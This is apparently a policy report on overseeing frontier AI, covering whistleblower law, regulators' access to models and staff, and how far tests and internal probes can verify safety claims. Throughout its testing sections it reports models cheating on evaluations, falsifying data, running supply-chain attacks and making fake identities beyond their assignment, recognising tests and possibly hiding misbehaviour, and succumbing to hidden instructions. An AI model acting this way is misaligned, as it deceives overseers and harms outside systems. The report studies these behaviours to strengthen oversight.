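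If the company dismisses a whistleblower and she sues, she must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. This helps her a great deal, because the company holds most of the evidence about its own motives. A judge can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues.

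The protection has three important limits:

- **Who it covers.** A covered employee is one whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The bill once protected contractors too, but legislators removed them. A network engineer who notices test agents sending data to another company may not qualify, since managing that risk isn't her job. California's general whistleblower law protects her if she reports a suspected breach of the law, but the attack on Hugging Face shows how unclear it can be whether a company has broken this one.
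- **Whom she may tell.** The chapter covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. It doesn't cover telling a journalist or the company that the agents attacked.
- **What she may report.** A danger that is serious but not catastrophic, and that breaks no part of the act, falls outside the chapter. A chatbot that harms individual teenagers is an example.

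Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, and to use it an employee needs only to believe her report in good faith. The report goes to the company's directors, except any she accuses. Anonymity may offer little protection in practice, because if only four people knew about a failed test, their manager can probably guess who reported it.

Illinois uses the same definition of a covered employee, and its act creates confidential reporting channels and protections, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). New York's original act banned retaliation, but the amended one doesn't, so employees there must rely on the state's general labour law. The EU applies its existing Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the AI Act. The directive protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, and in some circumstances it protects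 people who go to the press. It would therefore protect more of the people likely to see something wrong.

Legal protection doesn't remove the risk to a whistleblower's career. Kwon and Casper add that an insider has to recognise a problem and understand why it matters legally before she can report it. Whistleblowers may also become rarer as models do more of the research. If hundreds of agents run a test overnight, there may be no human witness, and the logs would then be the only source.

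The public knows very little about the reports California has received so far. Incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers' reports are all exempt from the state's public records law. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. Both annual reports will contain only anonymised and combined information.

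The first figures will probably be small, because few companies are large and advanced enough for the law to cover. A count of zero incidents could mean that nothing serious happened, that companies didn't look, or that what they found didn't fit the four clauses. New York's first annual report is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029, so for the next year California's figures can't be compared with any other state's.

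## Getting access to models, records and staff

To check a company's incident report, someone outside the company has to read the logs, question the staff or run the model. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the legal power to demand much of this access. American state officials have very little such power. The British and American government institutes that test new models rely on companies' agreement to do so.

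### Four kinds of access

The usual classification comes from Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

| Access | What the inspector gets | Two questions it can answer | One it can't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and read outputs | Does the chatbot answer a particular dangerous question? Does it score two identical CVs differently when the name changes? | Did the model refuse, or did a separate filter block its answer? |
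| Grey-box | Some internal information as well, such as the probability of each possible next word | How close did the model come to giving a different answer? Does it predict a certain article suspiciously well? | Would a little more training bring back a dangerous ability? |
| White-box | The model's weights and internal activity, and the ability to train it further | Would a little more training bring back a dangerous ability? Does the model internally register a user's politics? | Did the company know about a danger before release? |
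| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, test results and help from staff | Did the company leave a bad result out of its report? Who approved the release, and what had they read? | How will the model respond to an attack that nobody at the company has tried? |

Black-box testing works on any model, is easy to repeat, and shows how the actual product behaves. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* therefore argues that every audit should include at least black-box testing. In 2021, Google went further and told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Google was partly right, because the code that trains a model reveals little about what the model has learned. But inspectors also want the weights and the test records, which reveal much more.

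Casper and colleagues object to relying on black-box tests mainly because nobody can try every input. Testers can prove that a model gives dangerous answers by finding one, but they can't rule such answers out, even after seeing a thousand safe ones. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

Testers with white-box access can use a program to calculate which changes to a prompt most increase the chance of a harmful answer, instead of guessing. They can also train the model on a few harmful examples, which can almost entirely undo its safety training and reveal what it could already do.

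Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may flatter users by agreeing with their politics. A black-box tester can compare many conversations but may miss the ones in which it happens. A white-box tester can check whether the model's internal activity differs at all between conservative and liberal users. If no such difference exists, the model has nothing to adapt its answers to. (A failed search is weaker evidence than that, since the tester's tools may have missed the difference.)

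### What has changed since 2024

In early 2024, outside audits of closed models were voluntary and, as far as the public knew, involved black-box access and a few documents. Some companies now allow more. Anthropic, for example, let a METR researcher attack its internal monitoring for three weeks. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products. Deeper access usually comes through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and the company can influence the timing, the scope and what the assessors publish.

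The technical case for white-box access has become stronger. Models can sometimes distinguish tests from real use, which makes their behaviour in tests less reliable as evidence. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites an experiment in which simple detectors that read a model's internal activity caught 95 to 99 percent of its deceptive answers, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. Outside verifiers generally lack the access to run such detectors on commercial models.

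The biggest change is in EU law, which now lets a regulator demand all four kinds.

### What the European Commission can demand

The Commission would normally begin with Article 91 of the AI Act, which lets it request the documents that a developer of general-purpose models must keep and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer has complied. The request must state its purpose, the deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for their answers.

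Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself when the answers to its requests aren't enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. In the second case it doesn't need to have sent a request first, though it must consult the board of member states' representatives.

Article 92 mentions access through a programming interface and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 10, is far more specific. The Commission may ask for the weights, the computers that host the model, the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The company must not impose technical limits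 that materially impede the evaluation, such as an interface too slow to run the tests.

The Commission can also make the company switch off logging of what the inspectors do. This keeps the test questions secret from the company.

Outside experts may carry out the evaluation. They must declare their interests, and the Commission must consider any contracts they had with AI developers during at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but has no veto under the regulation.

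If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission request that the developer reduce the risk. The Commission can also request that the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. In urgent cases, if the Commission finds an infringement on first examination, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings.

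These powers are weaker for staff. Articles 91 and 92 don't mention interviews or visits to a company's offices. According to Mondaq, Article 75a lets the AI Office do both, but only when it investigates AI systems within its exclusive competence, such as products whose maker also built the underlying model. That would presumably cover ChatGPT, but it is less clear that officials could use Article 75a to question an engineer about a model that OpenAI uses only internally.

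### How the Commission has used these powers

In August, besides chasing missing training-data summaries, the AI Office asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. (Mätzler dates the requests to August 24. Mondaq gives August 29, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had reported them by August 26.) Mätzler notes that the document was titled "Simple request for information". A company may ignore a simple request about some AI systems, but Article 91 obliges developers of general-purpose models to answer.

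In October several outlets reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on other organisations. The questions the outlets listed closely match those from August, so it is unclear whether the AI Office had sent anything new by then. The Office did send new questions on November 6, when it asked both companies how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

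Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists that both companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If so, asking the companies more questions will not be enough. The AI Office could probably request the raw logs under Article 91 and search them itself, but it would need staff who know what to look for.

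So far the Commission has announced requests for information but no finding that either company broke the law. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement.

### Whether the Act covers models in testing

OpenAI and Anthropic might also argue that the Commission had no right to ask. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that they disagree because the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

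A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepts that the rules don't apply during testing, but says they begin to apply once a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This fits the exemption's apparent purpose, since a test that stays inside a laboratory affects nobody else. The lawyers' reading of the text is simpler, because an accident during a test doesn't put a model on the market.

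If the lawyers are right, the Commission could still demand records about models already on sale, but it might have to wait until a new model is released before demanding records about it. Both companies have signed the EU's code of practice, which covers a model's whole life, so they would find it awkward to refuse. Legislators could settle the question by stating that the exemption ends when a model under test reaches systems that its developer doesn't control.

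### What American state officials can inspect

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 give state officials no right to examine a model, enter an office or interview staff. If a California official suspects that a published test result is false, SB 53 doesn't entitle her to see the model's answers, and the unredacted reports that the company must keep might only summarise them. However, the state's Attorney General can subpoena records under his general powers, as he has done with OpenAI.

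New York's supervising office can add reporting duties, so it could require companies to file test records routinely. But it couldn't run the model to check them. In Illinois, the private auditor will have access that the state lacks.

Seth and Sankarapu compare the access that legal claims depend on with the access that outside verifiers have. They examined seven laws and policies in detail and gave only SB 53 their worst rating. In their view, California kept SB 1047's concern with catastrophic risk but removed the means of checking it. They slightly overstate the change by listing civil penalties as removed, since SB 53 still has them. Their ratings also predate the Commission's July regulation, which would probably improve the EU's rating.

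### Government institutes that rely on consent

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can't compel a company to let them test its models, but companies have given them a lot of access. CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 for access to major models before and after release. In September 2025, Anthropic wrote that it had given both institutes versions of its models with different levels of protection, including versions with none.

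For a while, voluntary agreements secured better access to models than EU law did. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May 2026 that only the British institute had tested Anthropic's Mythos model directly. The Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times without getting access, while OpenAI had offered the Commission GPT-5.5 Cyber without being asked. Since August, the Commission no longer has to wait for companies to offer access.

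Voluntary access can still let testers examine unreleased models without a legal argument about whether the law applies, and companies may be more open with testers who can't fine them. But a company can postpone a test until just before release, withhold a model or end the arrangement, and the institute has little to bargain with. A government that relies on voluntary testing for warnings could lose access when a company has something to hide.

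Models with published weights are an exception because evaluators can download them without the developer's permission. In 2025 CAISI evaluated such models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but it had no access to the company's internal test results or staff.

### Researchers and the decision against X

None of the four frontier laws gives university researchers a right to examine a model. They can test public chatbots, but a company's terms of service may forbid attempts to get dangerous answers, so researchers who test for such answers can lose their accounts. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that companies promise not to ban or sue researchers who test in good faith.

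The nearest legal precedent is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers very large online platforms and search engines. Platforms must give qualifying researchers access to public data, such as posts, without undue delay. To see private data, a researcher must apply to a national regulator, which checks her independence, her funding and how she will protect the data. A platform can ask the regulator to change the request if sharing the data would expose trade secrets or create a serious security weakness, but the platform must propose another way to provide the information.

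In December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for three breaches of the act, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting the data automatically, and the Commission found that X's application process created unnecessary barriers. X could therefore undermine researchers' right of access without openly refusing to comply.

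The Commission took two years to decide the case, which it had opened in December 2023, and X then had 90 working days to submit a plan for improving access. The decision came about 18 months after the European elections of June 2024, too late for a researcher who had wanted X's data to study them. AI companies replace their models within months, so a similar dispute over a model could outlast its time on the market. Legislators who create an access right should therefore set deadlines, override contract terms that defeat the right, and require companies to preserve old versions while a request is pending.

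Article 40 would also need changes to suit AI. Much of what people post on X is public, but chatbot conversations are private, so most research on them would have to go through a regulator.

### Trade secrets, stolen weights and private conversations

Companies have good reasons to worry about deep access. A rival could save years of work by learning how a model was made, and a criminal with stolen weights could remove the safeguards. Millions of people have also told chatbots things they wouldn't want an inspector to read.

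Theft of the weights is the easiest of these risks to guard against, because inspectors can use a model without taking a copy. Casper and colleagues suggest letting inspectors work in a secure room at the company, or through an interface that runs their programs on the company's computers. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is 800 gigabytes. If the room's only connection allowed out 10 megabytes of results a day, copying the weights would take about 219 years. Someone must still check the results, since certain calculations can help an outsider reconstruct parts of a model.

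A size limit doesn't protect trade secrets, because a valuable training method may fit on one page. The best safeguard for such secrets is to let fewer people see them. Brundage and colleagues suggest having part of an audit team read the most sensitive material on-site under a strict nondisclosure agreement. Casper and colleagues say employees may be a greater danger than auditors, since companies constantly recruit each other's researchers. On-site inspection is normal in more dangerous industries. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, has more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.

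Secure computing can let an evaluator test a model without obtaining it or revealing the test questions to its developer. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes an arrangement in which the developer supplies the model, the evaluator supplies the questions, and both review the program that combines them. A protected chip then runs the program and reveals only the result. The board warns that this is unlikely to withstand every attack by a government. For tests between rival countries, it suggests data centres that they build and guard together.

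To protect users' privacy, a regulator can begin with a program that searches conversations on the company's computers and returns only totals. If it finds 200 relevant conversations among 10 million, a few inspectors can read those 200 with names and contact details removed. Some users will still be identifiable from what they wrote, so the inspectors also need a legal duty of secrecy.

The Commission has the right to switch off logging, but a company that can't see what inspectors do also can't detect theft by one of them. An independent body could keep the log and open it only after a suspected leak. The July regulation requires outside experts to maintain security protocols, but it sets no detailed security standard for the experts or for the Commission's own computers.

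These arrangements address most objections to giving a few qualified people access. They are a much weaker defence of giving access to hundreds of researchers, because each additional person could leak information.

### Checking a claim that a company tested without safeguards

Suppose a company asked a model 200 questions about dangerous biology and reported that all safeguards were off. The model answered 60 correctly (30 percent), below the company's danger threshold of 35 percent. A regulator suspects that some safeguards were still on and lowered the score. It should make the following requests in order and stop once it has an answer. In the EU, it could use Article 91 to request the documents and Article 92 to get access to the model.

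1. **A list of every safeguard and its setting during the test.** This settles what the company means by "without safeguards". It may have switched off the filters but used a model that it had trained to refuse dangerous requests.

2. **The configuration files, the tested model's digital fingerprint and a record of every run.** These settle whether the list matches what the company did, and whether it ran the test several times and reported the lowest score.

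3. **All 200 answers.** If 50 of them are refusals, a safeguard was still working. The model then got 60 of the other 150 right, or 40 percent. Nobody knows how it would have done on the 50 it refused, so its score without refusals could be anywhere from 30 to 55 percent.

4. **Separate conversations with the people who ran the test.** They can explain gaps in the records and say who chose the settings. The regulator may have to rely on volunteers or written questions.

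5. **Black-box access to the tested version, with a switch for each filter.** By repeating the test, the regulator can settle whether the reported score was right and how much each filter changes it.

6. **White-box access to the same version, on the company's premises.** Inspectors first compare its fingerprint with the one in the records, to make sure that the company hasn't substituted another model. They then train it to stop refusing, using examples that contain no biology so that it doesn't learn the answers. If the score rises from 30 to 50 percent, the refusals were hiding an ability that the company should have reported. If it stays at 30, the company's result is probably sound, unless the model is also getting answers wrong on purpose.

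## Testing whether a safety claim is true

A regulator who has the model, the records and the staff's cooperation still has to decide what a test result proves. One success can prove that a model has an ability, but failures can't prove that it lacks one. Yet much of the reassurance in a model report comes from absence claims, meaning claims that the model lacks a property such as a dangerous ability or a hidden objective.

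### What one success proves

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it built without deliberately leaving a way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network in every run they completed. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would manage it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

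These results show whether the two models can take over this network under these conditions. The models' safeguards were off, no human defenders were watching, and an error in the router's configuration let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up but warned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

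The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, which is much weaker evidence than a success would be. AISI notes that better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve a model's results, so it describes its findings as minimum capabilities, not upper limits. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost about $50 and its median run $168, so a tester who stopped every run at $40 would probably have reported that the model couldn't do the task.

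### What 1,000 clean trials show

Suppose a tester runs n independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^n. The tester wants the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean result 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.3 percent. The true rate may be zero, but the tester can't rule out 0.3 percent, which would mean about 30,000 failures in 10 million uses. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure.

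OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task and found that it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. A tester who stopped after 100 runs would have had an 84 percent chance of seeing no falsification. When Apollo's instructions explained the harm that false data would do, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. That puts the upper bound on the falsification rate at 0.015 percent, but only for this task with this explanation.

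The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Neither is usually true:

- **Testers repeat themselves.** If 1,000 trials consist of 10 questions asked 100 times each, and failure depends mainly on the question, the tester has something closer to 10 trials. The upper bound is then about 26 percent.
- **Attackers look for failures.** Ordinary questions may almost never get a dangerous answer, but once someone finds a prompt that does and posts it online, thousands of people can use it. Attackers can also keep trying. The security company Gray Swan tested whether instructions hidden in material such as web pages could redirect a model. With 15 attempts per scenario, it estimated a success rate of 8.5 percent against Astra and 27.0 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol.
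- **Failures can spread.** About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face after communicating with each other. A calculation that treated them as 700 independent trials would have greatly underestimated the chance of so many failing at once.

### Models that recognise tests

An AI model may be able to tell when it is being tested and behave better as a result. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which kind it was reading. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest closed model from each company did better than its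 predecessors.

This shows what models can do when asked, not whether they think about tests unprompted or behave differently when they suspect one. Researchers look for unprompted suspicion in the reasoning that models write before answering. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the share of reasoning with such suspicion rose from 2 to 20.6 percent over one experimental training run. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported a rise from 20 to 80 percent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tests differed, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. In Apollo's tests of Astra, the share was 41.1 percent at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the maximum.

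All these figures are lower bounds on recognition, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises half of 1,000 trials. The tester then has at most 500 useful trials, and the upper bound on the rate of misbehaviour doubles to 0.6 percent. If the model recognises every trial without indicating it, the tester learns nothing about how it behaves in real use. Apollo, which had only three days to test Astra, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

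Testers can reduce the problem by making tests more like real work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, and had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol do the next step of each. Another AI model simulated the tools' responses. An AI judge comparing Astra's version with the original mistook Astra's for the real one 42.6 percent of the time, where a perfect imitation would fool it 50 percent of the time. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's tasks and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. When OpenAI left out tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol.

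This is good evidence that Astra behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks inside OpenAI. It is weaker evidence of how Astra would behave in a hospital, and it doesn't rule out that Astra recognised some of the simulations without writing that it had.

### Cheating and the choice of score

A test result also depends on what the tester counts as success. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

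| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the calculation | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, which might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Long tasks are also scarce, with only five of METR's 228 taking 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

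If a safety framework set its danger threshold at 50 hours, whether GPT-5.6 Sol had crossed it would depend on the scoring method. METR still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, but it based this on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A regulator should ask for the result under every reasonable scoring method and for the number of runs in which the developer found cheating.

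AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined for cheating in hacking tests attempted it, although nobody had prompted them to. The rates ranged from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. One model, given a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's test systems.

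When AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. They also often left it out of their written reasoning. AISI therefore combines an automated monitor with staff who read the transcripts. It knows of no successful cheating in the results it has published, but it treats the rates of cheating it detects as lower bounds. Success on a test proves that a model has an ability only if someone has checked how the model succeeded.

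Scores can also become less informative over time. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) explains that a fixed test stops distinguishing between models once they can all answer most of its questions, or once the questions have leaked into training data. It recommends publishing how testers build and run a test while keeping the current questions secret. A transparency rule that required developers to publish every question would make later results less reliable.

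### Safeguards on or off

AISI has also tested whether Astra would attack systems outside its assignment. The tests simulated difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other AI models imitated every website and tool, so Astra couldn't damage anything real. AISI switched off the filters that normally block such attacks.

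Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on, in 29.2 percent of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval.

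Small changes in the instructions mattered a great deal. AISI's earlier results, which OpenAI included in the system card, show this behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent) when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was in scope. When AISI ruled it out more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500. (The 12 percent and 29.2 percent figures may come from different versions of the test.)

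In July, an OpenAI spokesperson objected that similar AISI tests involved "reduced safeguards, under conditions that do not reflect ordinary use" (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). That objection is fair if the claim is that the public product is safe. But tests without safeguards show what could happen if the filters failed, if a thief stole the weights or if the company's own staff used the model unfiltered. A developer that makes claims about both the product and the model needs to test with safeguards on and off.

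A model's test results depend on the situation as well as the safeguards. OpenAI gave Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target in the surrounding system, which a well-behaved model should have left alone. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4 percent of cases at its maximum reasoning setting, while Astra never attacked it. Astra therefore did much better than Sol in this test but much worse in AISI's, although both tests measured willingness to attack systems outside the assignment. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI amended it to stress that an absence of failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

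In AISI's test, Astra often reasoned that it might be in a simulation, and sometimes identified real flaws in the environment. If Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the 29.2 percent is weaker evidence of danger. But a model's belief that it is in a test is not much of a safeguard, because in earlier incidents models from other companies wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before going outside their assignment.

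### The argument against behavioural tests

Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests, which observe only what a model does, can't verify the most important absence claims. Their argument has five steps:

1. Laws and policies increasingly call for evidence that models have no hidden objectives, won't escape human control and lack catastrophic abilities.
2. Developers and outside testers mostly offer behavioural tests as evidence.
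3. A model that hides a property during tests produces the same results as a model that doesn't have it.
4. Further behavioural tests can't separate these two models, however many of them testers run.
5. Evidence from inside the model might separate them, but independent testers seldom have the necessary access, and the methods are immature.

They conclude that claims resting on behavioural tests alone are "fragile". Such a claim may be true, but the evidence doesn't justify people's confidence in it.

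The first step overstates what some laws require. SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risk and summarise the results, but not to prove that a model is harmless. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that many laws may deliberately require a careful process because proof is unattainable. Their argument still applies to a company that chooses to state in its model report that a model has no hidden objective.

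The third step is true of a model that hides something perfectly, but real models make mistakes. If a deceptive model revealed its deception once in every 1,000 trials on average, the chance of it never doing so in 10,000 trials would be less than 1 in 20,000. Behavioural tests are therefore good evidence against clumsy deception. But nobody knows how often a model slips if nobody has ever caught it, and more capable models may slip less.

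METR raised this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and shared it. METR added that it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Just over two months later, OpenAI reported that Astra misbehaved less in most tests and mentioned tests more often in its reasoning. Either better training or better concealment could explain the drop in misbehaviour.

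Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are enough for some purposes, such as proving that a model has an ability or measuring bias. They also consider the objection that regulators rely on testing in aviation and medicine. They answer that engineers and doctors understand the likely failures fairly well, and that physics or chemistry limits what can happen. Nobody has a comparable understanding of how frontier models fail.

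A more promising objection is that developers could limit the damage a model can do, whatever its objectives. They might restrict its access and monitor its actions, then hire people to try to defeat those controls. Seth and Sankarapu reply that this shows that the controls work, not that the model is trustworthy. A regulator may find it more useful to know whether the controls work, because people can test that directly. But if the model is better at evading controls than the testers are, their failure is only weak evidence that the model would fail too.

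### Evidence from inside the model

The strongest reply to Seth and Sankarapu's argument is white-box access, which the European Commission can now demand. They themselves cite a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues in which teams competed to find a model's hidden objective. Teams with tools for examining the model's internal activity did materially better than a team without access to the training data. Seth and Sankarapu also cite a 2026 experiment in which auditors caught an overt saboteur.

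The competition shows that skilled people with deep access can find a hidden objective. It doesn't isolate the value of the internal tools, because access to training data may also have helped the successful teams. A regulator should therefore ask for both kinds of access.

An audit that finds no hidden objective in a model doesn't prove there is none, but researchers can estimate how strong that evidence is by planting objectives in models and counting how many the auditors find. Suppose auditors find three out of four and never report one that doesn't exist. If an official thinks a new model has a 10 percent chance of having a hidden objective, then 100 out of 1,000 such models would have one. The auditors would pass 25 of those by mistake, along with the 900 that have none. The chance that a model has a hidden objective after a clean audit is therefore 25 in 925, or 2.7 percent. That is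 a useful reduction, but it assumes that objectives that arise by accident are as easy to find as planted ones.

Researchers also use probes, which are classifiers that read a model's internal activity. To build one, researchers record this activity while the model gives answers known to be honest or deceptive, fit a simple formula that separates the two, and test it on new answers. The detectors that caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers with 1 percent false alarms were probes. Their AUROC, here the chance that a probe gives a random deceptive answer a higher deception score than a random honest one, was between 0.96 and 0.999.

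Probes can reveal things that a model's answers don't. In another experiment that Seth and Sankarapu describe, the internal signal for refusing a request dropped sharply partway through the model's reasoning, before it answered.

But a probe may be detecting the wrong thing. If all the deceptive examples came from role-play, for instance, it might have learned to recognise role-play. Individual parts of a model also tend to respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers can easily misread them. Seth and Sankarapu therefore propose that developers support a claim, such as that a model reliably refuses to help with bioweapons, with three kinds of internal evidence:

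- a probe that identifies the requests the model should refuse
- an experiment that replaces some of the model's internal activity with activity from another input, to test whether it really drives the refusals
- a comparison of the model before and after safety training, to see whether that training produced the mechanism

An independent body would set minimum scores, and a verifier would repeat the work on secure hardware and publish the results, including failures. Seth and Sankarapu say that probes and smaller versions of the replacement experiment are already feasible for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full set of tests isn't feasible for the largest models. Developers might also learn to train models that satisfy a probe without behaving any better. Seth and Sankarapu think that if a trial of the proposal fails, governments should narrow the claims they ask companies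 to support.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate probe can produce mostly false alarms when deception is rare. Suppose a probe catches 95 percent of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest ones. If a company runs it on a million answers, 100 of which are deceptive, it will catch about 95 deceptive answers and wrongly flag about 10,000 honest ones.

| | Deceptive answers | Honest answers | Total |
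| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Alarms | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are right, or about 1 in 106. If staff needed five minutes to check each alarm, they would spend about 841 hours finding those 95 answers and would still miss the other five.

The same probe would look excellent in a laboratory test. On 1,000 deceptive and 1,000 honest answers, it would raise 960 alarms, and 950 of them would be right. A company could truthfully publish these results and still leave readers far too confident in each alarm.

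Counting the alarms wouldn't reveal the deception either. If every answer were honest, the company would expect 10,000 alarms, but the actual count would often differ from that by 100 or more by chance. The deceptive answers would add only 94 alarms, too few to distinguish from this variation.

A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If another detector had the same accuracy and its errors were independent, about 90 deceptive and 100 honest answers would trigger both detectors, so nearly half of the answers flagged by both would be deceptive. Two probes reading the same internal activity would probably share many errors, so a better second check might compare the model's answer with a log of its actions.

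The company could also use the probe where deception is more likely, such as on answers about a model's own mistakes. If 1 in 100 of those answers were deceptive, about half the alarms would be right even without a second check. A regulator should therefore ask how common the company thinks deception is in the answers it monitors, and how many alarms its staff checked and confirmed.

### The strongest evidence for each claim

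| Claim | Strongest evidence now available | What remains uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model can do a dangerous task | A repeatable success, with a transcript that someone has checked for cheating | Whether it would succeed under other conditions |
| The model rarely fails in ordinary use | Many varied trials based on real tasks, with the number of failures and an upper bound | New uses, deliberate attacks and tests that the model recognised |
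| A safeguard resists attack | Skilled attackers' results over a stated number of hours, including every successful attack | Whether later or better attackers would succeed |
| The model can't do a dangerous task | Failure after testers have removed refusals, trained the model further, and given it good tools and a large budget | Deliberate underperformance and better methods that nobody has tried yet |
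| The model doesn't deceive its users or developer | Realistic tests, probes and checks of the model's actions that all point the same way | Rare deception, and deception unlike the examples used to build the probes |
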